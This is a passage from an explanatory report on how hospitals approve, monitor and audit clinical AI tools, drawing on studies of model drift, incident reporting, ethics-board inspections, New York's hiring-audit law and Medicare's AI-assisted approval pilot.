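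Tools that write text, such as AI scribes, also often depend on a language model that a different company hosts. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that such companies can update a model without changing the address that other software uses to reach it, and that their release notes rarely disclose what the new version does worse. The scribe's vendor may not notice the change, and the hospital is even less likely to.

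A model's accuracy can change measurably over time. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, researchers had GPT-4 determine from interviews what had happened to patients in a clinical trial. They repeated the task in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and accuracy differed between the dates by more than chance would explain. Companies also retire old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five replacements of a retired model were made after it had stopped working, which leaves little time to test the substitute.

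*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that whoever deploys a model keep a fixed set of test cases, rerun them after each update, and review the tool if the results cross a preset limit. For an AI scribe, these could be 50 recorded consultations with known allergies and doses. Checking the resulting notes at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. A hospital that doesn't hear about updates would also have to run the test on a schedule, and an error could go unnoticed until the next run.

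### What monitoring can catch

Joyce and colleagues and the Royal College of Radiologists recommend much the same preparation. A hospital needs:

- a list of every AI tool in use, with its version and a named owner
- a way to collect the tool's outputs and compare them with what happened to patients
- limits, set before launch, that trigger a review or a pause
- someone with the authority to pause the tool, and a way of working without it
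- notice of updates from the vendor

Since October 2024, British regulations have required health care providers to keep the first item, including version numbers, for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionizing radiation. The rural hospital could write down most of this list in an afternoon, but collecting and comparing the data is harder.

The most direct method, outcome tracking, checks how many flagged patients really had the condition, but it is slow. To detect a drop like the VA's, from 18.3% to 14.3%, with the usual statistical settings, a hospital would need about 1,330 flagged patients from before the change and as many from after. The rural hospital's sepsis alert would go off about 850 times a year, so the hospital would need more than a year and a half of alerts from each period. Outcomes also arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, a sepsis diagnosis took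 3 to 14 days to reach the records, and another tool's outcomes took two to eight weeks.

Once a sepsis alert is in use, patient outcomes can also be a misleading measure of its accuracy, because a patient who avoids sepsis thanks to early treatment will count as a false alarm.

Alert rates are much faster to check. The rural hospital would expect about 16 alerts a week. If an update tripled the rate, as happened at the breast screening site, staff would see almost 50 in the first week, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But a steady rate doesn't show that a tool is flagging the right patients. The VA's score flags a tenth of patients by design, so its alert rate could not have revealed the change that Kolla and colleagues found. Kopanitsa suggests also watching for missing and late data, which a hospital can see at once. This would probably be the cheapest early warning for a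 small hospital, although it doesn't directly measure accuracy either.

The committee then has to decide how large a change requires action. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. If its disagreement with radiologists rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review the affected cases and watch the tool more closely until it found the cause. For a larger problem, the department could suspend the tool.

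Detecting that rise reliably takes about 320 cases per audit. If a department audited only 50 cases and paused the tool whenever it saw four or more disagreements (8%), it would pause the tool after about one audit in 16 even if nothing had changed. It would also sometimes miss a real rise, so a small hospital has to accept unnecessary pauses, late pauses, or both.

### Tools that write and act

Like testing, monitoring is harder for text tools than for a sepsis alert, because a note or summary has no single correct version to check against. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button so users can mark strange output. This is simple, but it collects only the errors users notice, and people tend to trust confident text.

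AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, add the risk of wrong actions. In *AI governance has to follow the work*, Josephson (2026) describes work at the software company Oracle on agents that handle referrals between doctors. Such an agent might read the referral, suggest a department, put the patient in a queue and update the record. Josephson argues that a hospital should distinguish where the software advises from where it has permission to change something.

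Errors can accumulate over the steps. If each of those four steps goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all four go right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). With 1,000 referrals a month, nearly 80 would have an error. In the arrangement Oracle described, a staff member checks each suggestion and could catch many of these errors. But if the agent can put patients into a queue by itself, nobody may notice a mistake until a patient asks why no appointment came.

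An approval of an agent therefore needs to state what the agent may do as well as which product it is. The hospital also has to monitor the agent's actions and access as well as its text. It could log each action, count how often staff reverse one, and check whether anyone has given the agent access to more systems since approval. If the committee approved the agent when it could only draft referrals and it can now send them, the approval no longer covers what it does.

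### Tools that nobody approved

Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed staff and students at the University of Arizona's medical school in Tucson and the Banner hospital there. The only AI tool the institutions provided at the time was one from Oracle that wrote clinical notes. Of the 44 respondents, 43 had used other AI tools for work in the previous six months, some for help with diagnosis.

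Only 2.2% of the roughly 2,000 people who were sent the survey responded, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if no nonrespondents had used such tools, to almost 100%, if all of them had. The survey shows that some clinicians use tools their institutions don't provide, but it gives almost no information about how many do. It also counted emails and teaching materials as work, and some of that use may not have broken any rules.

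In a larger survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) questioned 518 US health care workers online in December 2025, half of them providers and half administrators. About 40% had come across an unauthorized AI tool at work, 17% said they had used one, and 10% had used one for direct patient care. Even if the respondents were typical, the true share of users could be higher, because some may not have wanted to admit it. Wolters Kluwer sells hospitals software that advises clinicians, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved rivals.

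Some people blame strict or slow approval for unauthorized use. Yaw Fellin of Wolters Kluwer argues that staff may take risks when they have no approved option. The Arizona survey fits that argument, since a doctor who wanted AI help with a diagnosis had no approved tool. Wolters Kluwer reports that among providers who admitted unauthorized use, 45% gave faster work as their main reason and 24% better functions.

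But slightly more than 24% gave curiosity or experimentation as a reason, and faster review wouldn't stop that. Only 29% of providers said they knew the main AI policies where they worked, so some may not have realized that they needed approval. The group giving these reasons was also small, only about 44 providers if they admitted unauthorized use at the same rate as everyone else. Neither survey compared hospitals with fast and slow approval, so the claim that slow review drives staff to unauthorized tools is plausible but untested.

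Some hospitals have responded by offering staff an approved chatbot, often one that can read patient records. Bryan Health in Nebraska first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review, so that simple requests don't wait behind difficult ones. Surescripts, which runs an electronic prescribing network, tells employees which models they may use for which purposes, according to Josephson. Specific rules like these are easier to follow than an instruction to use AI responsibly.

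A hospital can also block public chatbots on its own computers, but staff can still use them on their phones. The hospital may then know less than before about what staff type, because it has no record from their own devices. An approved alternative at least gives the hospital logs. Neither survey measured whether blocks or approved alternatives reduce unapproved use.

Staff can now also make tools themselves. At a 2026 conference, an Oracle manager described how AI could help someone build an application in a day. If a nurse builds a program to sort patient messages, there is no vendor, contract or purchase request, so the hospital may learn of the program only when something goes wrong.

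### Incident reports

An incident report may be the first sign that a tool is bad, whether a committee approved it or never saw it. In most hospitals, staff report errors and near misses to an internal safety system. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its reporting form. When someone uses the flag, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation and record the cause, the event's severity and the hospital's response.

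AI problems get reported only if somebody suspects the AI. MedStar Health has a way to report them, but Raj Ratwani of MedStar called it "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, because staff may blame a problem on something else. Patients and families often notice harm first, but they rarely know that a tool such as a sepsis alert is running. An alert that fails to fire is especially hard to report because nothing appears on the screen.

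Where a report goes next depends on the tool and the place. US hospitals must tell the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death, but this duty doesn't cover software that isn't regulated as a device. Under the Joint Commission's guidance, reporting AI events is voluntary. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to report harm and near misses from imaging AI to the national device regulator, whether or not the vendor does.

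Pennsylvania hospitals must report safety events to a state database. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the agency that runs it, asks staff to include the word "AI" and the name of the software in their descriptions, so that it can find patterns and share them across the state. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) is a first exploration of the AI events in the database. The agency expects reports to miss some events, for example when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation and nobody discovers the error until much later.

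A report is useful to others only if it contains enough detail. *From model failure to system harm* recommends recording the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did next, and how many times staff used the tool. Reports often leave out the number of uses. Suppose one clinic reports five invented symptoms in 1,000 AI notes, and another reports 20 in 50,000. The second clinic has four times as many reports, but the first clinic's rate is more than 12 times as high.

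*AI Morbidity and Mortality* adds that a review should preserve the logs and treat missing logs or an unknown tool version as a fault to fix. It also proposes reviewing clinicians' use of unapproved consumer tools in patient care, for which the hospital usually has no logs. Two reviewers classified all five example cases the same way, but their initials suggest that both helped write the framework, so outsiders might agree less often.

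When one hospital finds a fault in an AI tool, others usually learn of it slowly, if at all. The Cleveland researchers presented their finding at a radiology conference, which did not warn hospitals that had the same update but sent nobody. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of imaging AI in British hospitals, so a department that finds a fault can look up others that use the same product and tell them. In the United States, the American College of Radiology collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each hospital.

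In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose a similar registry for higher-risk AI devices with inconsistent output. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary data, and the registry would send warnings to those hospitals, the manufacturer and, where appropriate, the FDA. It would depend on voluntary participation, which Coleman and Pencina expect partly because companies and hospitals want to avoid lawsuits. Joyce and colleagues, however, think fear of legal trouble can discourage reporting, and they suggest that lawmakers consider protecting hospitals that share safety information.

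Pooling reports matters most for rare failures. Suppose a tool seriously harms one patient in 20,000, and staff recognize and report one such case in ten. The rural hospital, with 6,700 visits a year, would see a case about every three years and report one about every 30. A hundred hospitals of that size would report three or four a year, and if those reports went to one place, someone could notice the pattern within a year or two.

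## What does an audit on request find?

Pooled incident reports can show that a tool is failing somewhere. An outsider who wants to know whether a particular hospital reviewed the tool properly needs that hospital's own records. Under an audit on request, someone has to decide to ask for them. Suppose a state health official asks the rural hospital for its records on the sepsis alert two years after the committee approved the alert.

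### From the request to the file

Two federal overseers have audited ethics boards this way for decades. The FDA inspects boards that review studies of drugs and medical devices. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the health department, inspects boards that review research the department funds or conducts. Some inspections are routine, with the overseer picking the board, and others are for cause, following an allegation. For fiscal years 2010 through 2021, GAO found that 92% of the FDA's inspections were routine, while 67% of OHRP's were for cause.

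The official is probably writing to the rural hospital because of a specific event, such as a nurse's complaint or the death of a patient for whom the alert never fired. The official could ask for what FDA inspectors request from an ethics board: the written procedures, the list of members, up to 12 months of minutes, and the files on a few decisions. FDA inspectors also interview members and staff.

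The hospital puts the file together itself. In a 60-bed hospital, the IT manager who gathers the documents may also have voted for the alert. Even without forgery, the file can mislead because the hospital can send its best examples. Suppose it uses 20 AI tools and reviewed five of them badly. If the hospital chooses which three files to send, the official may see only good reviews. If the official chooses three at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad review is 60%.

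The official needs a complete list of tools to choose from at random, and that list usually comes from the institution too. City & State (2026) describes a state audit of New York City's use of AI, in which the city relied on its agencies to report the tools they had. A chatbot that a nurse uses on a phone will not be on these lists.

An official can test only what the hospital kept. The policy and minutes can still be read two years later, but the vendor may have replaced the version of the alert that the committee approved, and the hospital probably can't run the old one. Unless the hospital stored the scores and outcomes from a silent trial, the official has only the committee's summary of how the alert performed.

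### Paperwork, procedure and performance

An auditor of the sepsis alert might check that the records exist, that the committee followed its procedure, or that the alert works. Checking that the records exist takes an afternoon. Checking the procedure means comparing the policy with what people did. For example, the auditor looks for the dates and data of any silent trial the policy requires, and asks committee members who was in the room for the vote. Checking that the alert works means finding the patients who had sepsis and counting how many it flagged in time, which takes data, a definition of sepsis and some statistical skill.

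Most publicly known audits check only records or procedures. In its formal letters to ethics boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP sometimes looked more closely at a board's judgment, and faulted boards that had approved studies without enough information about the risks. Neither agency measured whether the boards' reviews had made participants safer.

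Medicare's audits of private health plans come closer to measuring performance. Auditors sample coverage requests and claims and check whether the plan handled them accurately and on time, according to WilmerHale's *2024 CMS Audit and Enforcement Report* (2025). They also found that some plans did not track and correct problems at their vendors. An auditor could test a sepsis alert the same way, by sampling 30 patients with sepsis from the hospital's records and checking when, or whether, the alert fired for each.

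An auditor who judges substance needs an agreed standard, as OHRP learned from a trial of oxygen levels for premature babies. The trial ran at 22 sites from 2004 to 2009, and more babies died in the group that received less oxygen. OHRP began a for-cause inspection in 2011 and found in 2013 that the ethics board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. It then paused its compliance actions while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" meant, and it was still finalizing that guidance in January 2023. The rural hospital's official would have a similar problem if the committee had never written down how many sepsis cases the alert had to catch, because there would be no standard for judging an alert that caught 60%.

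### When skipping the review is cheaper

Audits can also improve reviews that no auditor ever looks at, if institutions expect to pay for bad ones. Let *C* be the extra cost of reviewing a tool properly instead of going through the motions, *p* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit detects a bad review, and *F* the penalty. An institution that cares only about money gains by reviewing properly only if

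*C* < *p* × *d* × *F*.

Suppose a proper review costs $200,000, the chance of an audit is 1% a year, and an audit detects half of bad reviews. To deter a bad review, the penalty must then exceed $200,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $40 million. A fine of that size could close a 60-bed hospital, so a regulator would be unlikely to impose it, and the hospital would know that.

The necessary penalty is lower if auditors can look back over several years. With a 1% chance of an audit each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 4.9%, and the penalty for skipping a one-time $200,000 review needs to exceed about $8 million. Raising *p* or *d* lowers the necessary penalty in the same proportion, so doubling the number of audits deters as much as doubling the fine.

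GAO's 2023 report provides real inspection rates for the same calculation. GAO counted about 2,300 ethics boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organizations, and many boards are subject to both overseers. The last two rows of the table are illustrations. They assume that 5% of the studies a board approves have a serious flaw, that inspectors recognize every flawed study they open, that OHRP opens 40 studies, and that reviewing properly costs the organization an extra $200,000 a year.

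| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards overseen | 1,481, in 1,042 organizations | 2,149, in 1,641 organizations |
| Inspections, fiscal years 2010–2021 | 1,599, or about 133 a year | 88, or about 7 a year |
| Inspections a year per 100 organizations | About 13 | About 0.4 |
| Studies that inspectors examine | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Chance that the sample includes a flawed study | 14% | 87% |
| Penalty needed for deterrence | About $11 million | About $51 million |

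On these assumptions, the FDA's frequent, brief inspections deter more than OHRP's rare, thorough ones, but each gives weaker evidence about the board inspected. If an inspector opens three studies and finds all of them sound, up to 63% of the board's studies could still be flawed, at 95% confidence. If the inspector opens 40 and finds all of them sound, the upper limit is about 7%.

Actual penalties were mild. The FDA put 4% of its inspections in its most serious category and restricted eight boards in 12 years, for example by stopping them from approving new studies. An organization therefore had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of such a restriction in any one year. OHRP imposed no restrictions, and two organizations chose to dissolve their boards after inspections. OHRP found violations in 52% of its 29 routine inspections, so the small number of penalties doesn't necessarily mean that most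 boards follow the rules. It also found violations in 2022, in its first routine inspection of a board with no tie to a research institution.

The overseers choose boards partly by how many studies each one reviews, a number the boards report themselves. GAO found 96 organizations that had reported identical totals for each of their boards. One of them had eight boards and reported their combined total for each, which overstated the average board's workload eightfold.

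According to a later GAO update, the FDA calculated in 2024 that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the number it carries out. The FDA now plans to apply the five-year schedule only to independent boards, which review about half of the clinical research it regulates but had made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. In December 2025, OHRP reported that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements.

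Federal bodies have been asking for measures of boards' effectiveness since 1998. GAO attributed the delay partly to the lack of any validated measure and partly to the difficulty of separating a board's contribution from that of the sponsor, the institution and the researchers. It closed its recommendation on the subject after the agencies met with experts, although they adopted no new measure.

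Inspections that mostly catch missing paperwork may also lead institutions to spend on paperwork instead of on testing their tools. Suppose 13% of hospitals are inspected each year and the fine for any failing is $1 million. Inspectors notice missing meeting minutes 90% of the time, but a worthless local validation only 5% of the time. Skipping the minutes then costs a hospital an average of about $117,000 a year in fines, while skipping a proper validation costs $6,500. A hospital that cared only about money would keep good minutes and neglect validation.

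### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses it must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the software's results by sex and race. The employer must post the audit's findings and tell candidates about the software.

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked whether employers had posted audit reports and notices to candidates. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

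This does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. Some employers may use no such software, or may have posted a report where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Their sample also leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates.

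The posted reports may be the favorable ones. They gave 386 impact ratios, each of which is one group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the most favored group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a posted report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone sue the employer under federal law.

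*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also left auditors, or whoever sets their standards, to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

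Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They work for a consultancy that sells such audits, so they gain if employers worry about enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's. They also report that the 32 names came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that had posted nothing would not have been on those lists, so the companies most likely to face a check were those that had complied at least in part.

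The department relied mainly on complaints to find everyone else, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's 311 line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most calls don't reach the department.

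Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law is unclear about what counts as one violation. If the city detects one problem in 17, an employer certain to be checked would expect to lose at most about $32,000 by breaking the law. With a 1% chance of a check, the expected loss would fall to about $320.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, and ask employers to demonstrate their software. It declined to study why complaints are rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them, and it would not promise to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department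 had this power and rarely used it.

### Liability, reputation and professional duty

Many institutions review AI without any threat of an audit. Most hospitals with predictive AI said in 2024 that they had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, though they faced no routine federal inspection of that work. The deterrence condition leaves out the other benefits of a good review, which for most hospitals are probably larger than the expected fine.

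A hospital that harms patients may have to pay them. Suppose a proper review lowers the chance of approving an unsafe alert from 20% to 5%, and an unsafe alert has a 10% chance of leading to a $5 million settlement. The review then saves the hospital an average of $75,000 in settlements (0.15 × 0.1 × $5 million). That alone would not cover a $200,000 review, but the review also keeps the hospital from buying software that doesn't work and its staff from acting on bad advice.

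Liability can also discourage a careful review, since a patient's lawyer could use a written record of any fault the review finds. Wright and colleagues suggest that liability may be why some employers paid for audits and kept them private, and that others may prefer not to know what an audit would find. A hospital lawyer might similarly advise the committee to write less down.

An institution's reputation depends only on what outsiders can see. An employer that posts a favorable audit looks better than its competitors, and Wright and colleagues note that this sometimes leads companies to comply with rules that don't apply to them. For a sepsis alert, outsiders usually see only that a committee exists, so a careful review earns the hospital little credit.

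A pharmacist who would feel responsible for a patient's death has a reason to read the vendor's file closely even if no auditor ever asks about it. This sense of professional duty is probably the strongest motive for careful review in many hospitals. But it doesn't give a hospital the statistician or the number of sepsis cases needed to test a tool, and outsiders have no way to check it.

### What Medicare's records revealed about its AI vendors

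Medicare's six-state WISeR pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals shows what an outsider can get by demanding records. The Medicare agency has far more access than most auditors because it pays the vendors and receives their reports. Before the launch, lawyers told health care providers to expect routine audits of whether the vendors' decisions matched Medicare's criteria, according to Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse*.

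The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) lists the agency's letters to four of the six vendors as requests for information or for corrective action plans. The letters therefore show that the agency had concerns about four vendors, but not that all four had broken their agreements.

The best-known case is Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington State. CMS required a corrective action plan because Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit for decisions. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), these findings concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. An auditor can easily identify late decisions from the times when requests arrived and were decided, but a clinician has to read the patient's file to find a wrong denial.

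Other records contain more about what happened than about why. EFF's account of roughly 1,000 released pages describes one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. EFF opposes the way the program works. A high denial rate doesn't prove the denials were wrong, since Medicare set up the pilot to stop wasteful treatment and a clinician has to review every denial.

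The payment terms make the accuracy of denials more important. Vendors earn a share of the spending they avert, and a low quality score reduces their payment by only 5% to 10%. Even after the full 10% cut, a vendor would earn more if it averted at least 12% more spending by denying more requests (1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008), as long as patients did not win those cases on appeal. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty is a small fraction of what the vendor can gain.

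One vendor, Innovaccer, warned the agency about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The agency launched on schedule, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An auditor who looked only at Innovaccer's approval rate from those weeks could have concluded that the software was lenient, when it was switched off.

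EFF had also asked for any tests of the vendors' AI for accuracy, bias or invented information. Its list of the documents released so far includes contracts, status reports, payment rules and complaints, but no such tests. The agency is still handing over records, so tests may exist. Even after a lawsuit, the public still knows very little about how well the AI works, though it knows a good deal about how late the decisions were.

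### Hospitals that volunteer for an audit

A hospital can also invite auditors in. The Joint Commission (2025) and the Coalition for Health AI planned a voluntary certification in responsible AI that covers the institution, not its tools. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission's leaders designed it to suit small rural clinics as well as large health systems.

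The first award went to Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey.

Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) gives an account of the audit by Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer. The surveyor picked an AI tool from the inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data the network had used to evaluate the tool, the steps it took to introduce it, and how it had rated the risk. Joint Commission surveyors call this a tracer and also use it in ordinary hospital inspections. The surveyor chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the network's biggest suppliers.

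The surveyor then asked people who used the tool how they used it. Klein said these conversations covered whether staff followed the tool slavishly or didn't know it existed. An emergency nurse said staff treated its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

This is a better audit than a postal request for documents. The surveyor chose the tool, so the network could not offer its best file, and the interviews could expose a policy that nobody followed. The audit is good evidence about procedure, but Klein does not describe the surveyor recalculating the tool's accuracy, and the inventory was the network's own. The account comes from an executive of the organization that won the award.

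Hospitals that expect to fail are unlikely to apply, just as employers with bad audit results may not post them. An outsider can therefore infer something favorable about a hospital that has a certificate, but very little about a hospital without one, which may have a poor process or may not have had the time or money to apply. The rural hospital could be in either position.

### Records worth asking for

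The rural hospital's official would learn most from the data behind the committee's test. Minutes might record only that the alert "performed well in a pilot". With a table listing the scores, their times and whether the patient had sepsis for each of the trial's 3,350 visits, the official could check that the alert caught 24 of the 30 cases. The official could also try other thresholds to see whether the committee had chosen the one that gave the best result. The hospital can remove names before sharing the table. It should also keep a dated record of the threshold and the definition of sepsis that it chose before the trial.

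Past refusals show that a committee can say no. A committee that refuses 30% of proposals in the long run has less than a one in a thousand chance of approving 20 in a row. Twenty straight approvals therefore suggest that the committee seldom refuses, but they can't show whether the proposals deserved approval. The log should also include deferred and withdrawn requests, with reasons.

An auditor also needs to know which version of the software was running on each date. In Cleveland, a file on version 1.3 of the heart-scan program would not have covered the stents and calcium scores that version 1.4 reported. With dated versions, the official could see whether the hospital had tested the version of the alert that was running when the patient died.

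Overrides are cases in which staff reject the software's recommendation. In Texas, clinicians overturned more than half of the cases that WISeR's AI had not approved. This could be found only because the records kept the AI's recommendation separate from the final decision. Records of sepsis alerts need the same separation. Suppose 13 of every 100 flagged patients have sepsis and nurses dismiss 95 of every 100 alerts. Even if all five alerts they accept are real, they have dismissed at least eight real cases. The alert might therefore do patients little good even if its measured accuracy is high.

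An auditor can check whether the committee reacts to bad news by comparing the date of a serious incident report with the date when the committee reopened its approval, if it ever did. Hospitals also need to keep all these records long enough for an audit. A European deployer may lawfully delete its logs after six months, and an official who arrived after two years would then have no logs to check.

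An auditor can use made-up cases as well as old ones. As one way to measure ethics boards, GAO suggests giving them mock protocols to see whether they notice the main problems. This would be an open version of the fake-device test. An AI committee could receive a vendor's file with a planted fault, such as a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. The auditor could then read the minutes to see whether anyone asked who had ordered the antibiotics, and when.

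## Would central, shared or accredited review do better?

Under local approval, 100 hospitals using the same sepsis alert would each review it separately, many of them with a few dozen cases or none. A regulator could instead review the alert once for all of them. Hospitals could also pool their testing and still make their own decisions, or an outside body could accredit the people who run the local reviews. Some critics want less review of any kind, because it delays useful tools.

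### Governance where the tool runs

Price (2022), in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, separates tools by how much they depend on their setting. A program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera should work about as well in Alabama as in Boston, so a national regulator can test it once. One national test isn't enough for a sepsis alert, because its performance depends on local patients and routines. It isn't always obvious which group a tool belongs to. Skin color affects how well software detects skin cancer, and image collections from different places contain very different patients, so a tool that looks suited to one national test may not be.

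Thorough local governance takes a lot of work. At Duke, clinical leaders first define what a tool should improve. Staff test it on old records, then on current ones, and then run it in the background, where a few testers see its output but may not act on it. The tool must then pass a prospective study before it enters routine care. The University of Michigan's committee runs a model in the background for at least six months, and its members do this on top of their other duties. Price calls it "a recipe for failure" to rely on every site that could use medical AI to build such a process for itself.

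A hospital without one tends to leave the checking to whoever uses the tool. Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that clinicians are poorly prepared for this. Many have little time, don't know how the software can fail, and tend to trust its advice over other evidence. They often miss a flawed model even when they get tools that should make its flaws visible, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarizes the argument. They also see too few cases to notice problems quickly. If eight nurses share the rural hospital's 16 alerts a week, each sees two and could take many months to notice that fewer were real than the vendor had promised.

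In *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022) also propose making local review the default. They would keep central review for tools that act without a clinician checking the result, could do serious harm, or are built for national use, such as a screening program. The sepsis alert is hard to classify because a nurse checks it and it wasn't built for a national program, but hundreds of hospitals use it and a missed case can be fatal.

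One of their main arguments is the volume of devices. They projected from the FDA's decisions up to 2020 that the agency would handle 185 AI devices in 2025 and 274 in 2030. The FDA's list has since grown from 903 devices in August 2024 to 1,357 in December 2025, or about 360 a year. The agency may have added some older devices late, but the load already seems to exceed the projection for 2030.

Panch and colleagues concede that their plan was not yet feasible. It would need a new medical specialty in clinical AI, clear rules on who is responsible for errors, shared data for testing, registries of patients affected by AI tools, and public involvement. A rural hospital can't create any of these by itself.

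### Doing the work once

In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (JAMA, published online December 2025), Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen ask whether it makes sense for thousands of health care organizations to do the same work independently. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may not be able to carry out a bias audit. They argue that a rational system could do much of the work once, with authority. Hospitals rely on state licenses instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but there is no equivalent licensing agency for AI.

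The comparison with doctors is limited because a newly hired doctor can notice that the laboratory is slow at night and adjust, while a sepsis alert can't. But even for doctors, a license doesn't replace local judgment, so the comparison supports a central check followed by a local one.

The best reason for central testing is the larger sample. The rural hospital would need nearly 50 years to collect enough sepsis cases to check the alert for one minority group, but a hundred hospitals of that size would together collect them in six months.

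The pooled figure is an average, so it could hide a hospital where the alert fails, but it makes the local check easier. Suppose a central test has shown that the alert catches 80% of cases, and the rural hospital only wants to know whether its own result is far below that. It could investigate if the alert catches 19 or fewer of its 30 cases. If the alert works as well there as elsewhere, the hospital would investigate needlessly about 3% of the time. If the alert catches only half of the cases there, the rule would trigger an investigation about 95% of the time. It would detect a smaller drop, to 70%, only about one time in four.

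The main difficulty is that nobody currently does the central part of the review for most tools. Palmieri and colleagues think the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all health care AI, and companies would have to invest heavily to produce the evidence it would require. A mistake in a central review would also affect every hospital relying on it at once.

### What an FDA clearance rests on

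The FDA already centrally approves AI that counts as a medical device, so researchers have been able to study how central approval works. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, collected the public information on all 903 AI devices on the agency's list in August 2024. The FDA had cleared 97% of them through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. This doesn't necessarily require testing on patients.

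The public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices. For another 24% they stated that no study had been done, and for the rest they had no information either way. Half of the reported studies had no description of their design, and only 12 were randomized trials. Just 29% had separate results for men and women, and 23% had results by age. A hospital could have found the share of cases a device catches for about one device in five.

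FDA reviewers may have seen more evidence than the agency published, because it publishes only a summary of the submission. A committee can rely on the unpublished evidence only by trusting the FDA's judgment of it.

Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the 510(k) comparison can also let performance decline over several generations of products. If reviewers accept any new version whose sensitivity is within three percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The comparison device can be quite different from the new one. In one case, the FDA cleared a program that looks for abnormal brain tissue on CT scans by comparing it with one that looks for abnormal breast tissue on MRI scans.

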